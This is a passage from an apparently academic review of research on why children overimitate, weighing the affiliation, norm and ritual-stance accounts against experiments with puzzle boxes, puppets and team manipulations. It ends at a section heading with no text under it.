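Marsh and colleagues (2014) also separate wanting to be like someone from wanting that person to know it. A child can enjoy doing as the adult did without an audience, but to win the adult over, the child needs the adult to see the copying or at least hear about it. Many of the experiments below vary the audience, so they test the second wish much better than the first.

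### Learning goals and social goals

In *Putting the Social Into Social Learning*, Over and Carpenter (2012) argue that the same children copy some demonstrations exactly and others selectively depending on their own goals, how much they identify with the demonstrator and the demonstrator's group, and the social pressure they feel.

A child with a learning goal wants to find out how to get a result, and she tends to leave out mistakes and inefficient steps. A child with a social goal wants to be more like the demonstrator, and she copies closely because a close copy shows the likeness better. Over and Carpenter (2013), in *The Social Side of Imitation*, describe the message of such copying as "I am like you". A child can have both goals at once, for instance when she wants to learn how people in her group do things.

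Copying can only help people make friends if those being copied respond well to it, and some evidence suggests that they do. Over and Carpenter cite an experiment in which 5- and 6-year-olds trusted an adult who had earlier imitated them more than one who had made her own choices. Children can also exploit this response. Ten-year-olds in a 1980 study by Thelen and colleagues imitated another child more when they knew they would later have to talk that child into something unpleasant.

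The theory's weak point is that a child's goal is hard to observe. Close copying doesn't show that the goal is social, since Over and Carpenter accept that a child who doubts her own ability may copy closely in order to learn. If copying is the only sign of the goal, the theory can fit almost any result. Marsh and colleagues similarly complain that nobody has yet worked out which cues lead a child to adopt a social goal or a learning goal. To test the theory usefully, researchers therefore need to change something about the demonstrator or the audience and predict in advance how closely children will copy.

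### Who is in the room

Nielsen and Blank (2011) showed 4- and 5-year-olds two ways of opening a puzzle box, one efficient and one with useless steps. Children were more likely to use the wasteful method if the adult who had demonstrated it was in the room during their turn, and tended to use the efficient one when they were alone. All of them had seen the efficient method, so a false belief about the box can't explain the difference. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, cite the result as an experimental demonstration of the affiliation account.

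A child who copies unnecessary actions while an adult is present may want to get on with the adult, but she may also be obeying because she expects the adult to check on her. Over and Carpenter treat social pressure as separate from the child's own goals. They cite a 2011 experiment by Haun and Tomasello in which 4-year-olds went along with a majority's obviously wrong judgement on about 40% of trials when they answered in public, and almost never when they answered in private. These children had presumably not come to want what the majority wanted. An adult's presence might also remind a child of what that adult did.

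In *Young children use imitation to communicate*, Altinok, Over and Carpenter (2023) call findings of this kind suggestive and ask for evidence that children try to make their copying visible. They put up a barrier that blocked the view between 5-year-olds and the adult who had demonstrated an action. Many of the children performed the action above the barrier, where the adult could see it, even though this often made the copy less accurate. A child would seem to have little reason to do this if she copied only to get a result or only because the adult's presence had jogged her memory. But she might do it to show the adult that she was obeying, so the experiment doesn't distinguish affiliation from obedience.

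Stengelin and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of an adult's presence more widely, with 125 children aged 3 to 8 from two rural populations in Namibia and from a German city. In all three groups, children copied more when the adult was present. The researchers concluded that overimitation has a social motive. In a separate task, they measured how readily each child tried to draw the adult back into an interaction, and found that children who did this more did not copy more.

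No single rule about audiences fits all the experiments. Marsh and colleagues (2019) found that children left alone copied as much as those the experimenter watched, and that children copied less only when the experimenter's back was turned. In McGuigan and Robertson's experiment, 3- and 4-year-olds used the efficient method whichever of the two other children had stayed in the room. They were watching children of their own age, so perhaps an adult's approval matters more to a preschooler than another child's.

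If children copy to bond, they might copy more when they do the task with someone. Rizvanović and colleagues tested something close to this with 101 children aged 3 to 6 in Vienna and Budapest. Each child watched either one adult open a wooden box or two adults open it together from opposite sides, and then took a turn alone or with one of the adults. The useless step was to touch the top of the box with a T-shaped stick. In half of the demonstrations, this took two hands, either both from one adult or one from each.

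The researchers expected children to copy moving the stick most often after seeing two adults move it together. Instead, 58% copied this step after watching one adult and 49% after watching two, a difference that could easily be chance. The odds of copying were 1.44 times as high after watching one adult, with a confidence interval from about 0.7 to 3.2. Among children who saw two adults move the stick together, 54% copied the step, compared with 64% of those who saw one adult move it with one hand.

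Several things could explain this result. The two adults were told not to look at each other, and only one of them took out the prize, so children may have thought that one was helping the other. The child's partner also waited for the child to reach for the stick first, which some children may have read as reluctance. Rizvanović and colleagues also suggest that watching a single adult may already be so social that a partner adds nothing. That would be more convincing if the rate had been close to 100% instead of 58%.

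### A silent stranger and an unkind painter

Hoehl, Zettersten and colleagues (2014), in *The role of social interaction and pedagogical cues*, tested whether children need any relationship with a demonstrator to copy unnecessary actions. In the experiment, which later became part of the thesis *Why do we imitate nonsense?*, 99 five-year-olds could win stickers by using a magnetic rod to get golden marbles out of a clear box. A demonstration added four useless steps, such as clapping and pushing a lever that did nothing.

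Some children watched a friendly adult who had already played a game with them and talked to them throughout. Others watched a stranger who walked in while the friendly adult sat writing with her back turned. The stranger said he or she wanted stickers, performed the whole sequence without looking at the child, collected the stickers and left. Every child then took a turn alone in the room, after hearing that they could get the marble out however they wanted.

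After that turn, a different adult demonstrated the efficient method, and the child had another turn, again alone. The table shows the average number of useless steps, out of four, that children performed. Children who had seen no demonstration averaged 0.40.

| Who showed the useless steps, then who showed the efficient method | After the useless steps | After the efficient method |
|---|---|---|
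| Friendly adult, then silent stranger | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| Silent stranger, then friendly adult | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Friendly adult, then another friendly adult | 1.89 | 0.54 |

Children copied the stranger as much as they copied the friendly adult. Hoehl and colleagues had predicted otherwise, as would the simplest form of the affiliation account. The children had no bond with the stranger, who could not see them and had shown no interest in them. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that children may still have wanted to affiliate with the stranger as long as nobody closer to them had shown another way. This is possible, but it extends the idea of affiliation to anyone at all. It is also hard to reconcile with Marsh and colleagues' explanation for the turned back, that children lose interest in copying an adult who snubs them, because the stranger had snubbed the child from the start.

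The adult's friendliness did matter in the second half of the experiment. Children mostly kept doing the useless steps after a stranger showed them the shorter way, and cut back on them after a friendly adult showed it. But they cut back most when both adults were equally friendly and they had no reason to prefer either. Perhaps a friendly adult who demonstrates a shortcut also shows the child that it is allowed. We can't tell from this experiment, because the friendly adult was also more familiar and behaved like a teacher.

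*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, a 2021 study by Schleihauf and Hoehl, used the same box but gave 5-year-olds a reason to dislike one of the two demonstrators. The child and three experimenters sat colouring pictures. One experimenter proudly showed hers to the others, and a second tore it up and threw it in the bin. A third comforted the victim and gave her a new picture. For some children, the experimenter who tore up the picture then demonstrated the useless steps, and the comforter later showed the efficient method. For the rest, the two swapped roles. The children again took their turns alone.

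Children who had watched the unkind adult performed an average of 1.61 useless steps, well above the 0.60 for children who had seen no demonstration. They may have copied her out of fear, as they might a bully, but Schleihauf and Hoehl think this unlikely because she had left the room. Children who had watched the kind adult averaged 2.14. Schleihauf and Hoehl report no difference between the kind and unkind groups because the gap was not statistically reliable, but it is almost half a standard deviation, and a study with about thirty children in each group would often miss a real difference of that size. The result therefore shows that children will copy someone they have good reason to dislike, but not that they copy that person as much as anyone else.

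This experiment gives only weak evidence that kindness mattered later on, though a preference for the kind adult may exist. After seeing the efficient method, children who had learned the useless steps from the kind adult still performed them more than baseline (1.21), while those who had learned them from the unkind adult did not reliably do so (0.97). But the two groups did not differ reliably from each other, and copying had fallen further in the group that began with the kind adult.

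### Teams, gender and language

The affiliation account also predicts that children copy members of their own group more than outsiders. Over and Carpenter cite work in which preschoolers and even infants preferred to copy people who spoke their own language. However, much of the infant research tested the copying of unusual but effective methods, such as switching on a lamp with the head, rather than overimitation.

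The thesis *Why do we imitate nonsense?* reports a direct test with the marble box. Five-year-olds and adults drew coloured shirts and celebrated being on the same team. Then a team-mate or a member of the other team demonstrated the useless steps, and the children copied both demonstrators equally. They also kept doing the useless steps after seeing the efficient method, even when a team-mate showed it. This is odd, because in the 2014 experiment a friendly adult had been enough to make children drop the steps. Schleihauf suggests that the shirts and cheering put children in a playful mood, in which they enjoyed the extra steps or took them for rules of a game.

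The demonstrator's gender did make a difference in the same experiment, but only for girls and only in the second half. Girls switched to the efficient method when a woman showed it to them and kept up the useless steps when a man did. Boys kept them up in both cases. Schleihauf thinks girls may have been keener to match their own gender and boys more caught up in the competition between teams. If the account were right, gender should have affected both sexes from the first demonstration, so this result supports it only partly at best.

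Wilks and colleagues found a clearer effect of teams. As Schleihauf and Hoehl describe the study, children aged 4 to 8 saw two equally inefficient ways of doing a task, one from their own arbitrary team and one from the other. They tended to follow their own team, even after its members had behaved badly. Since neither method was more efficient, the children lost no efficiency by following their own team.

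Reviewers don't always agree on what these studies found. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *I wanna be like you*, cite Gruber and colleagues (2019) as showing that preschoolers overimitate team-mates more than others. But according to the title of Gruber's paper, group membership influences social identification more than it influences social learning or overimitation.

### Whether sociable children copy more

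If children copy to get closer to people, children who care more about closeness should copy more. Stengelin and colleagues found no such link, and neither have several other researchers. Marsh and colleagues asked parents to rate the social skills of the children in their 2014 experiment, but the ratings did not predict copying. In an earlier study of preschoolers, Dragon and Poulin-Dubois found no link between overimitation and parents' answers to a questionnaire about their children's social affiliation.

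Their 2025 study looked for the link at the age when overimitation may begin, testing 73 infants aged 16 to 21 months, averaging about 18. An experimenter opened three boxes with toys inside, each time using two useful actions and one useless one, such as tapping the lid. The infants copied 89% of the useful actions but only 16% of the useless ones, and 41% of the infants copied at least one useless action. The study had no comparison group of infants who hadn't seen a demonstration, so some of those counted as copying useless actions may just have been playing with the boxes.

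To measure affiliation separately, the researchers showed the infants films in which a woman and a humanoid robot each held up a soft toy. The same toys then appeared below the screen, as if the woman and the robot were offering them. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois expected infants who reached for the woman's toy to copy more useless actions. They found no such relationship, but the infants also showed no overall preference for the woman's toy. They chose it 51% of the time, no better than chance. Few had ever seen a robot, and its novelty may have made it more attractive than the woman. The study is therefore little evidence against the affiliation account, but it does suggest that whatever drives overimitation in preschoolers is weak at 18 months.

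Some researchers think that autistic children have less of a drive to be like others. If so, the affiliation account predicts that they will overimitate less. Marsh and colleagues reported in 2013 that autistic children did not copy visibly unnecessary actions in tasks that required little causal reasoning. Over and Carpenter had already pointed out that autistic children can imitate but tend not to do so spontaneously, and that they often do not copy the particular style of an action.

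However, Dragon and Poulin-Dubois list three studies, published between 2010 and 2021, in which autistic children copied about as often as other children. Marsh and colleagues point out that two earlier studies of this kind tested whether children copied an inefficient choice or use of a tool, which may involve learning about the object. Dragon and Poulin-Dubois suggest that the results vary because autistic children's social skills vary. Over and Carpenter also cite evidence that autistic people take less account of an audience when deciding how much to give to charity. So even if autistic children consistently copied less, the reason could be a weaker response to social pressure as easily as a weaker wish to be like someone.

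### Choosing between known methods

The demonstrator's identity seems to matter most when children know more than one way to do the task. The children in Nielsen and Blank's study and in the study by Wilks and colleagues had all seen two methods. Among the children who used the marble box, a friendly adult made a clear difference only after they had seen the shortcut. *Why do we imitate nonsense?* explains this by distinguishing blanket copying, in which a child reproduces what she saw without asking whether each step is needed, from reflective copying, in which she realises that she has a choice. Her liking for the demonstrator, her wish to follow a rule or her enjoyment of the extra steps can then decide whether she copies them.

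This helps to explain why affiliation appears in some experiments and not in others, but it needs a further assumption to explain why Marsh's children copied less when the experimenter turned her back, although they had seen only one method. Schleihauf proposes that some actions prompt reflection by themselves. A child may push a lever without thinking because levers usually do something, but a clap or a stroke of the lid is so plainly useless that she has to decide whether to copy it. This is plausible, though Schleihauf developed the idea largely to reconcile existing results.

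Either version of the affiliation account can explain why children's copying depends on who is present and how that person treats them. Neither explains nearly as well why 5-year-olds copied a stranger when nobody could see them, or why zoo visitors did so after the stranger had walked away. A wish to be like an adult, or to be liked by one, also gives a child no obvious reason to correct somebody else, yet most of the preschoolers in a 2012 experiment by Kenward protested when a puppet left out the unnecessary steps.

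## Copying because this is how it is done

A child who objects when a puppet skips a useless step seems to think the puppet has made a mistake. According to the norm account of overimitation, that belief is also why she copies the step herself. She takes the demonstration to show how people do this activity, and concludes that anyone taking part ought to include the step, even though it achieves nothing. A norm here is a shared standard of how something ought to be done, and people who depart from it can expect correction.

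Unlike a wish to be like the demonstrator, a norm applies to everyone who takes part, whether or not anyone is watching. For example, people who play patience alone mostly follow the rules, though nobody would know if they cheated.

### Two descriptions of one demonstration

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, break a demonstration into an unnecessary action A, a necessary action B and an effect E. Suppose an adult taps a box (A) and flips a switch (B), and the box opens (E). The child sees that only the switch opens the box, so she makes no causal mistake.

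She can still describe what she saw in two ways. The adult opened the box, and also performed a longer activity that consists of tapping the box, flipping the switch and opening it. What she should copy depends on which of the two she is trying to do. If she wants the box open, B is enough and A is a waste of time. If she wants to do the whole activity, she can't leave A out, because without it she would be doing something else.

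Football has the same structure. A player who only wanted the ball behind the goal line could carry it there, but that would not be a goal, because kicking or heading the ball is part of what counts as scoring. Pressing the switch on an electric kettle, by contrast, is only a means to hot water, so someone making tea could boil the water on a stove instead and the tea would be just as good.

On this view, overimitation needs no separate explanation. Children work out what someone is doing, as they do with any action, and sometimes conclude that the adult is performing the whole sequence A-B-E, not just producing E. Keupp and colleagues even call "overimitation" the wrong word for such cases, since a step that the activity requires is not superfluous. The standard definition still covers them, because the step only has to be causally unnecessary.

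Copying alone can't show how a child understands an unnecessary action. She may copy it because she thinks it helps produce the result, because the adult just did it, or because it is part of the activity. Keupp and colleagues therefore looked at how children react when someone else leaves the action out, and whether they still object once that person has achieved the result without it.

| Why the child copies A | A puppet skips A, and E has not yet happened | The puppet skips A and gets E anyway |
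|---|---|---|
| She thinks A helps to cause E | She may warn the puppet | She has no reason to object, and should stop doing A herself |
| She wants to be like the demonstrator | She has no obvious reason to object | She has no obvious reason to object, and may go on doing A |
| She thinks A is part of the activity | She may object | She may still object, and should go on doing A |

The right-hand column matters most. When the puppet opens the box without tapping, a child who thought that tapping opened it learns that tapping is unnecessary, but a child who thought that tapping was part of the activity learns nothing new, because the puppet has still left something out.

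### Asking children why

Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) concluded that norm learning explained overimitation better than a distorted causal belief did, because many of the 5-year-olds interviewed couldn't say why they planned to copy a useless step. This is evidence against a firm causal belief, since a child who had one could easily have said that the step makes the prize come out. It is weaker evidence for a norm, because although people often follow norms without knowing the reason, a 5-year-old who copies everything in case it matters, or because she likes the adult, might also be unable to explain why.

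### Correcting a puppet

Kenward (2012), in *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative and enforce their performance*, had a puppet sit with 48 children aged 3 and 5 while an adult demonstrated practical tasks that included an unnecessary action. When the puppet left the action out on its turn, most of the children protested, even after it had reached the goal, and some spoke in terms of rules. They also objected in comparison tasks where the puppet broke a convention or did something that made no practical sense, so protest alone doesn't show what kind of mistake a child thinks she has seen.

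In 2013, Keupp and colleagues varied how the adult presented the action. They tested 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds on three games. In one, the adult turned a clock hand on a separate box, which had no effect, and then lifted barriers so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell. In every game, the useless part stood apart from the working part. According to Lyons and colleagues, children should not think an action is causally necessary when it can't touch the thing it would have to affect.

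For half the children, the adult presented the action as a method. She first showed that the apparatus could ring a bell, then said she would show them something else, called "daxing", and performed the sequence twice. For the other half, she presented it as a way to reach a goal. She skipped the introduction, said she was going to ring the bells, and performed the same sequence twice.

Each child then had a turn while the adult looked away and pretended to write. Next the puppet played twice, once with the useless action and once without it, in varying order. After each of the puppet's turns, the adult asked whether it had played correctly. Finally the child had a second turn, having now seen the puppet ring the bell without the useless action.

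Every one of the 95 children copied the useless action at least once on the first turn, and all but one did so on the second, though they copied it somewhat less often. Children hardly ever protested when the puppet included the useless action, but they protested on 29% of the turns when it left the action out, and about half of them protested at least once. In 84% of this protest, children used explicitly normative words, such as telling the puppet that it must do it like this. Children protested more when the adult had presented a method, and this held when the researchers counted only protest after the bell had rung. The difference was small, explaining about 4% of the variation in protest overall and 6% after the bell.

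The adult's questions gave a third measure. Five-year-olds said more often than chance that the puppet was wrong to leave the action out and right to include it, most clearly when the adult had presented a method. Three-year-olds mostly said "correct" to everything, perhaps because they had no firm view or because the question was too hard. The second explanation fits other research, which finds that 3-year-olds protest against mistakes well before they can reliably describe them as mistakes.

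Mistaken beliefs about what made the bell ring explain little of this. The children had seen it ring without the useless action, yet they kept performing the action and asking others to do the same. Keupp and colleagues consider whether a causal belief could still account for the copying if children imagine that the action has some hidden, almost magical effect, like those people attribute to rituals. They reject this idea as far-fetched for a bell and a marble, and they know of no evidence that children think this way in such games.

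The drop in copying is harder for the norm account to explain, because seeing the puppet succeed should make no difference to a child who thinks the action is part of the game. Perhaps a few children were unsure what the action did and found out by watching the puppet. Others may have noticed that nobody corrected the puppet and decided that the action was optional.

The children's copying also didn't match their protests. All of them copied, but only about half ever protested. The adult's presentation affected how much they protested but made no reliable difference to how much they copied. Keupp and colleagues suggest that children who heard "ring the bells" may have taken the sequence for the adult's personal way of doing it, worth copying but not required of anyone, much as a child might copy a footballer's dance after a goal. That is plausible, but if it is right, a child can copy a useless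 action without thinking that a norm requires it. The experiment also had no group that saw no demonstration, so some children may have turned the clock hand because they enjoyed turning it.

Children who heard "ring the bells" sometimes protested. Keupp and colleagues propose that children are quick to see norms where there are none, a tendency they call "promiscuous normativity". They compare it with young children's readiness to assume that objects have a purpose.

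### The same step under two names

If a child stores both descriptions of what she saw, she should be able to choose between them when told what the task is. Keupp, Behne and colleagues tested this in *Over-imitation is not automatic* (2015) with 32 children aged about 3½ to 5½.

The experimenter first warned the children that she would sometimes do things that were "extra and silly", and practised spotting such actions with them. She then introduced a job, such as finishing a puzzle, and put in two loose pieces. The remaining pieces were under transparent cups fastened with Velcro. She said that she would now "dax", performed a useless action, undid the Velcro, turned over a cup and put the piece in place. On the child's turn, she asked the child either to dax or to find a puzzle piece.

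Children performed the useless action on 74% of trials when asked to dax and on 29% when asked to find a piece. Each child did both kinds of trial. All 29 children with complete data copied the useless action at least once when asked to dax, and 16 of them never did when asked to find a piece. The gap was already there on the first trial of each kind, when 15 children copied only under "dax" and 3 copied only under "find a piece".

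In the task with puzzle pieces under cups, the children could not simply have matched each phrase to a sequence they remembered, because they had only seen the experimenter open a cup as part of daxing. To find a piece efficiently, they had to separate the useful action from the useless one themselves. On six of the 17 occasions when children included the useless action after being asked to find a piece, they said that they were daxing. They had apparently chosen the longer activity knowing that it was not what the experimenter had asked for.

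These figures are hard to reconcile with automatic causal encoding, since all the children saw the same deliberate demonstration before they were given different instructions. A child who believed the useless action was needed to free the piece would have done it under either instruction. The training on silly actions may have lowered copying generally, but it can't explain the gap between instructions, because every child received it.

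In a second experiment, 30 children aged about 3 to 5 watched a puppet leave out the useless action. For half of them, the puppet said that it was going to dax, and for the other half, it said that it was not going to dax but was going to collect a puzzle piece. Seven of the 15 children who heard "dax" protested at least once, compared with two of the 15 in the other group. Six children in the first group and one in the second protested after the puppet had succeeded.

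The parsing argument predicts this, but the counts are small. For the difference between seven and two, the published test gives a p-value just under the usual threshold for statistical significance. An exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives about 0.11, so the result on its own is weak evidence. The earlier experiment, where the adult's framing had a similar effect on a larger group, lends it some support.

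Keupp and colleagues also tested whether the children who copied were the ones who protested when others didn't copy, as we would expect if the same belief caused both. They found no such link, but the test was weak. Each group had only 15 children, and they copied on 85% of trials, so copying varied too little to predict protest well.

### When the step breaks something

A norm is only one reason to act, and a sensible person will sometimes set it aside. Keupp, Bancken and colleagues (2016) showed preschoolers an unnecessary action that sometimes destroyed someone else's valuable object. The children often copied the action when it did no harm, but much less often when it did. They also criticised others less for leaving out the damaging action.

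Even when the action was destructive, children copied it more if the adult had introduced it as a conventional activity rather than as a way to get a result. So they seem to have given the norm some weight but cared more about the harm to the owner.

This is a better test of what children will give up than the race against the orangutan, where they lost only a game. It is also evidence against the claim that children copy compulsively, because a child who couldn't help copying deliberate actions would have gone on breaking things. But the result doesn't show that their reason for copying was a norm. A child who copied to please the adult might also stop rather than destroy someone's property.

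### Telling children how it should be done

If children copy a step because they think it is the proper way, telling them so should make them copy more. Bach and Pauen compared this wording with a neutral one in both settings of their cookie-jar experiment. The "proper way" wording increased copying when a stranger used it in the laboratory, but not when a caregiver used it at home.

That fits poorly with a simple norm account. Young children learn most of their rules from their parents, so a parent's "this is how it should be done" ought to count at least as much as a stranger's.

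Children may not need to be told that an action is the norm when they trust the person demonstrating it. Butler and colleagues (2015) point to evidence that 3-year-olds infer a norm just from watching a knowledgeable person use an object in a particular way, then expect others to do the same and protest when they don't. An experiment by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) found that this happens without normative language or any sign that the person is teaching. A caregiver who handles the jar confidently may therefore convey the norm without stating it, whereas a stranger in an unfamiliar room needs to state it.

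Alternatively, children at home may have discounted the instruction. They have presumably watched their parents open many jars without extra steps, so suddenly being told that a jar needs some odd treatment contradicts their experience. This reading also fits the norm account, because norms belong to particular settings and children would be right to doubt a new one that conflicts with how their own household does things.

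The third possibility is that a child in the laboratory who hears a stranger say how something should be done may take it as an instruction about what she is to do next. She would then be obeying, with no view about whether the step is right for anyone else. Bach and Pauen's design can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because the demonstrator and the place changed together. Having a stranger demonstrate at home, or a caregiver demonstrate in the laboratory, would help to separate them.

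The experiment also exposes a weakness in the norm account as its supporters usually state it. They say that children read the situation flexibly and copy when they judge that an activity is conventional. Almost any results can fit that claim after the fact, as the three explanations above show. The account can be properly tested only if it specifies beforehand which cues will lead children to see a convention. Naming the activity, as Keupp and colleagues did, is one such cue, and it worked. Normative wording seems an even more obvious cue, but it worked in only one of two settings.

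### Whether protest reports a norm or an adult's wishes

A child who tells the puppet "you must knock" may mean that knocking is the rule or that the lady wants them to knock. Either belief would lead her to protest after the puppet had succeeded and to say that it had played incorrectly.

Some features of the procedure support this doubt. Before the test games, the puppet made deliberate mistakes, such as pushing a puzzle piece into the wrong slot, to get children used to stepping in. In the 2013 experiment, the adult asked after each of the puppet's turns whether it had played correctly, so by the second game the children knew she cared about correctness. The 2015 experiment left out those questions, and children protested less, on 20% of the trials in which the puppet said it was daxing. Keupp and colleagues say the likely reasons include the missing questions and the more practical, less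 playful tasks.

But the warm-up and the questions can't explain why children objected to leaving the step out but almost never to including it. Nor can they explain why protest varied with the name of the activity, since the children had the same warm-up whichever name they heard. The adult also looked away while the puppet played, which makes it less likely that children were performing for her, although they were still being observed by a second experimenter, who was working the puppet.

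But the difference between names doesn't rule out deference to the adult. A child could think that the adult wants people to knock when they are daxing and doesn't mind what they do when they are looking for puzzle pieces. Keupp and colleagues find it quite plausible that a child who wants to get on with an adult will pay attention to what the adult wants in each situation. To explain protest, though, the affiliation account must also assume that the child thinks everyone else should try to please the adult. A wish to be liked doesn't imply this, and Keupp and colleagues call the assumption ad hoc.

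The reply works well against affiliation but less well against obedience. Young children often repeat an adult's instructions to one another, so a child who thinks an adult has told everyone to knock may pass the instruction on. She would be enforcing a rule, but one that rests on the adult's authority and might no longer apply if the adult changed her mind. Some philosophers would call that a norm too, but the difference matters for explaining overimitation because a child who defers to a particular adult should drop the step when that adult does, while a child who has learned how the activity goes should keep it.

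Keupp and colleagues suggest an experiment to distinguish copying to please someone from copying to do an activity properly. A partner whom the child would like to please takes part in an activity that calls for the whole sequence, but does only the steps needed for the effect. The child should leave out the useless step if the aim is to please the partner, and keep it if the aim is to do the activity properly. Keupp and colleagues concede that their own data can't decide between the two accounts, which they say may turn out to be complementary.

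A study that did not test overimitation suggests that children this young distinguish a rule from a person's wishes. Li, Britvan and Tomasello at Duke University designed an experiment to separate deference to adults, a wish to bond and a wish to fit in with the group, which Neuroscience News described in *Sometimes, Even 3-Year-Olds Just Want to Fit In With the Group*. They asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a pretend tea party. Children were more likely to give up their own choice when someone told them what people do at such parties than when the speaker only mentioned a personal preference, and it mattered little whether the speaker was an adult or another child. Simple deference to adults would not produce that pattern. However, choosing something for a tea party isn't an unnecessary step toward a goal, so the result shows that the wish to fit in exists at this age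 but not that it drives overimitation.

Whiten and colleagues raise a different objection. Visitors to Edinburgh Zoo copied a stranger who ignored them and did not name the activity. The researchers think causal explanations fit this better than social ones, and suggest that a fairly indiscriminate habit of copying lasts into adulthood.

Defenders of the norm account can answer that people pick up norms by watching, as the 3-year-olds in the 2011 experiment did, and that the visitors may have taken the useless steps for the rules of a game. But the zoo experiment recorded only what people did with the box and had no equivalent of the puppet, so we can't tell from it whether any visitors would have thought someone who went straight to the door had done it wrong.

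### Where a child's sense of norms comes from

Children's protest has also become evidence in a dispute about human evolution. In 2006, the philosophers Sripada and Stich proposed that people inherit mental machinery specifically for norms. In their account, one part detects the rules of the local culture and works out what they require. Another part stores the rules and makes people want to follow them for their own sake and punish anyone who doesn't. People learn the rules themselves, whether about hats or about whom they may marry, but inherit the capacity to handle them. Supporters of this view cite evidence that children act on norms from an early age, including Kenward's puppet experiment.

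The psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes the inference in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024). She argues that an ability's early appearance is good evidence of inheritance only if children have had too little information to learn it by then. Norms are a poor case for this because children get a great deal of information about them. Adults correct children directly, and also reveal their attitudes unintentionally through emotional reactions and casual remarks about what other people do. By the age of 3, a child may have had plenty of chances to learn that there is a right way to do things and that people comment when someone gets it wrong.

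Heyes also cites evidence that people easily come to see what is common as right. After hearing that a group usually listens to one kind of music, children between 4 and 13 disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and explained their disapproval in terms of what is allowed. Adults from 30 European countries tended to rate questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid tax, as more justifiable if they thought it was more common. Children even disapprove of animals that are unusual for their kind. Mental machinery built only for rules about what people must do should not confuse what is common with what is right so often.

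In the puppet experiments, a child who had seen an adult do something twice had seen the useless step both times. If children disapprove of whatever departs from the usual, she could object to the puppet without any idea of a convention that binds those who take part. The effect of naming the activity doesn't rule this out. In the 2015 experiment, the children had seen the adult put in two loose puzzle pieces without any useless step, so skipping the step was unusual for daxing but not for collecting pieces. Children who only kept track of what usually happens in each activity would have protested in the same pattern.

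Heyes argues instead that people inherit general abilities shared with other animals, such as learning from reward and punishment, and build specifically normative skills on these in childhood by talking and dealing with other people. She calls such a skill a "cognitive gadget" and compares it with reading, which is important and widespread but too recent to have evolved its own genetic basis. She defines normativity by what people do, namely complying with a standard, enforcing it and commenting on it.

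In the 2013 experiment, 3-year-olds copied the unnecessary step and sometimes protested when the puppet left it out, but only the 5-year-olds reliably judged the omission to be wrong. This difference would be expected if children gradually learn to think explicitly about norms from the people around them. It would also appear if the capacity were innate and 3-year-olds merely struggled with the question.

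The norm account of overimitation can survive whether or not Heyes is right to doubt that people inherit a psychology of norms. Keupp and colleagues rely on a general ability to interpret what people are doing, and their account needs only the claim that by about 3 a child can see a useless step as a required part of an activity. But Heyes's evidence that people confuse what is common with what is right makes that claim harder to prove from children's protests alone.

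Heyes also raises a problem with experiments in general. In economic games, people will pay to punish a stranger who has cheated somebody else, but studies in more natural settings find that they seldom do so when nobody is watching. Heyes thinks the games exaggerate the urge to punish because the players want to impress the experimenter. The puppet studies may have the same problem, since a child risks nothing by telling a puppet off and an adult was always somewhere in the room. We would learn more about where the habit comes from by measuring how often children correct one another over useless steps when no adult is there, and whether those who grow up with frequent correction do it more, than by running more sessions with a puppet.

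## The ritual stance

The norm account explains what a child does once she believes a useless step is required. It is less clear how she comes to believe this when nobody has named the activity or told her what is proper. One answer is that she infers it from the oddness of the step. She looks for a physical reason, finds none, concludes that none exists, and treats the step as a custom. Anthropologists and psychologists call this way of reading an action the ritual stance.

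### Unknown reasons and absent reasons

Herrmann, Legare and colleagues (2013), in *Stick to the script*, distinguish two stances people can take when watching an action. In the instrumental stance, they look for how the action physically produces its result, while in the ritual stance they look for the social convention behind it. A person may light a candle to find something in the dark or to mourn a death, and an onlooker has to work out which from the circumstances.

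For Herrmann and colleagues, the key difference between the stances is whether an action's physical reason is knowable in principle, rather than how much the onlooker understands. On the instrumental stance the reason is knowable, even if the learner doesn't yet know it, and on the ritual stance it isn't. For example, a passenger who has never driven can't explain why moving the gear stick changes how the car goes, but she assumes that a mechanic could. If the driver also crosses himself before setting off, she can't explain what that does to the car either, and she doesn't suppose that a mechanic could.

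The gear stick is an example from Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse (2022), in *Tradition and invention*, which builds a general theory of culture on the two stances. They stress that the distinction depends on the observer, who can get it wrong. Someone who hears that people first shook hands to show they carried no weapon may start to see a practical point in the custom. A light switch may look like part of a ceremony to someone who has never heard of electricity.

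Whether an observer thinks an action has a physical reason affects what it makes sense for her to copy. If she thinks it has one, she can copy everything and refine it later. If she thinks it has none, learning about the mechanism could not tell her which parts to leave out, and the only standard for doing it correctly is how other people do it.

Jagiello and colleagues use a story from Gergely and Csibra to illustrate how easily an observer can mistake the reason for an action. A cook called Sylvia always cut both ends off a ham before roasting it, as her mother had. Her mother, visiting years later, was astonished to see this, because she had only done it to fit the ham into a small roasting tin. Sylvia could have supposed that the cut let the juices out, that it marked the dish as belonging to her people, or simply that this is how one cooks a ham. The real reason was physical, and it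 stopped applying when Sylvia got a bigger tin.

### From Jain worship to preschoolers

The idea comes from the study of religious ritual. In *The Archetypal Actions of Ritual* (1994), the anthropologists Caroline Humphrey and James Laidlaw described the puja, a form of worship among Jains in India that includes bathing an idol and placing a flower on it. As Jagiello and colleagues recount, worshippers gave Humphrey and Laidlaw many reasons for placing the flower. Some hoped their spiritual knowledge would blossom like it, and others said its scent made worship more pleasant. Some said it meant nothing and they did it because Jain worshippers do.

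Humphrey and Laidlaw concluded that the meaning of a ritual action is not contained in the action itself. We usually work out what people are doing by asking what they intend, but in a ritual the procedure is settled in advance, and participants can all carry it out correctly while intending different things or nothing in particular. The reasons for its form seem to come from somewhere else, such as tradition, the ancestors or a god.

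This is a claim about people who take part in rituals. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse, a co-author of both papers on the stances, turned it into a claim about people who learn by watching, and at first also called the attitude the "normative stance". The evidence from the puja supports part of the newer claim, because it shows that people can keep up a shared procedure without sharing a reason for it. But it doesn't show that all the worshippers think a practical reason is impossible, since some offered one.

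### People acting in unison

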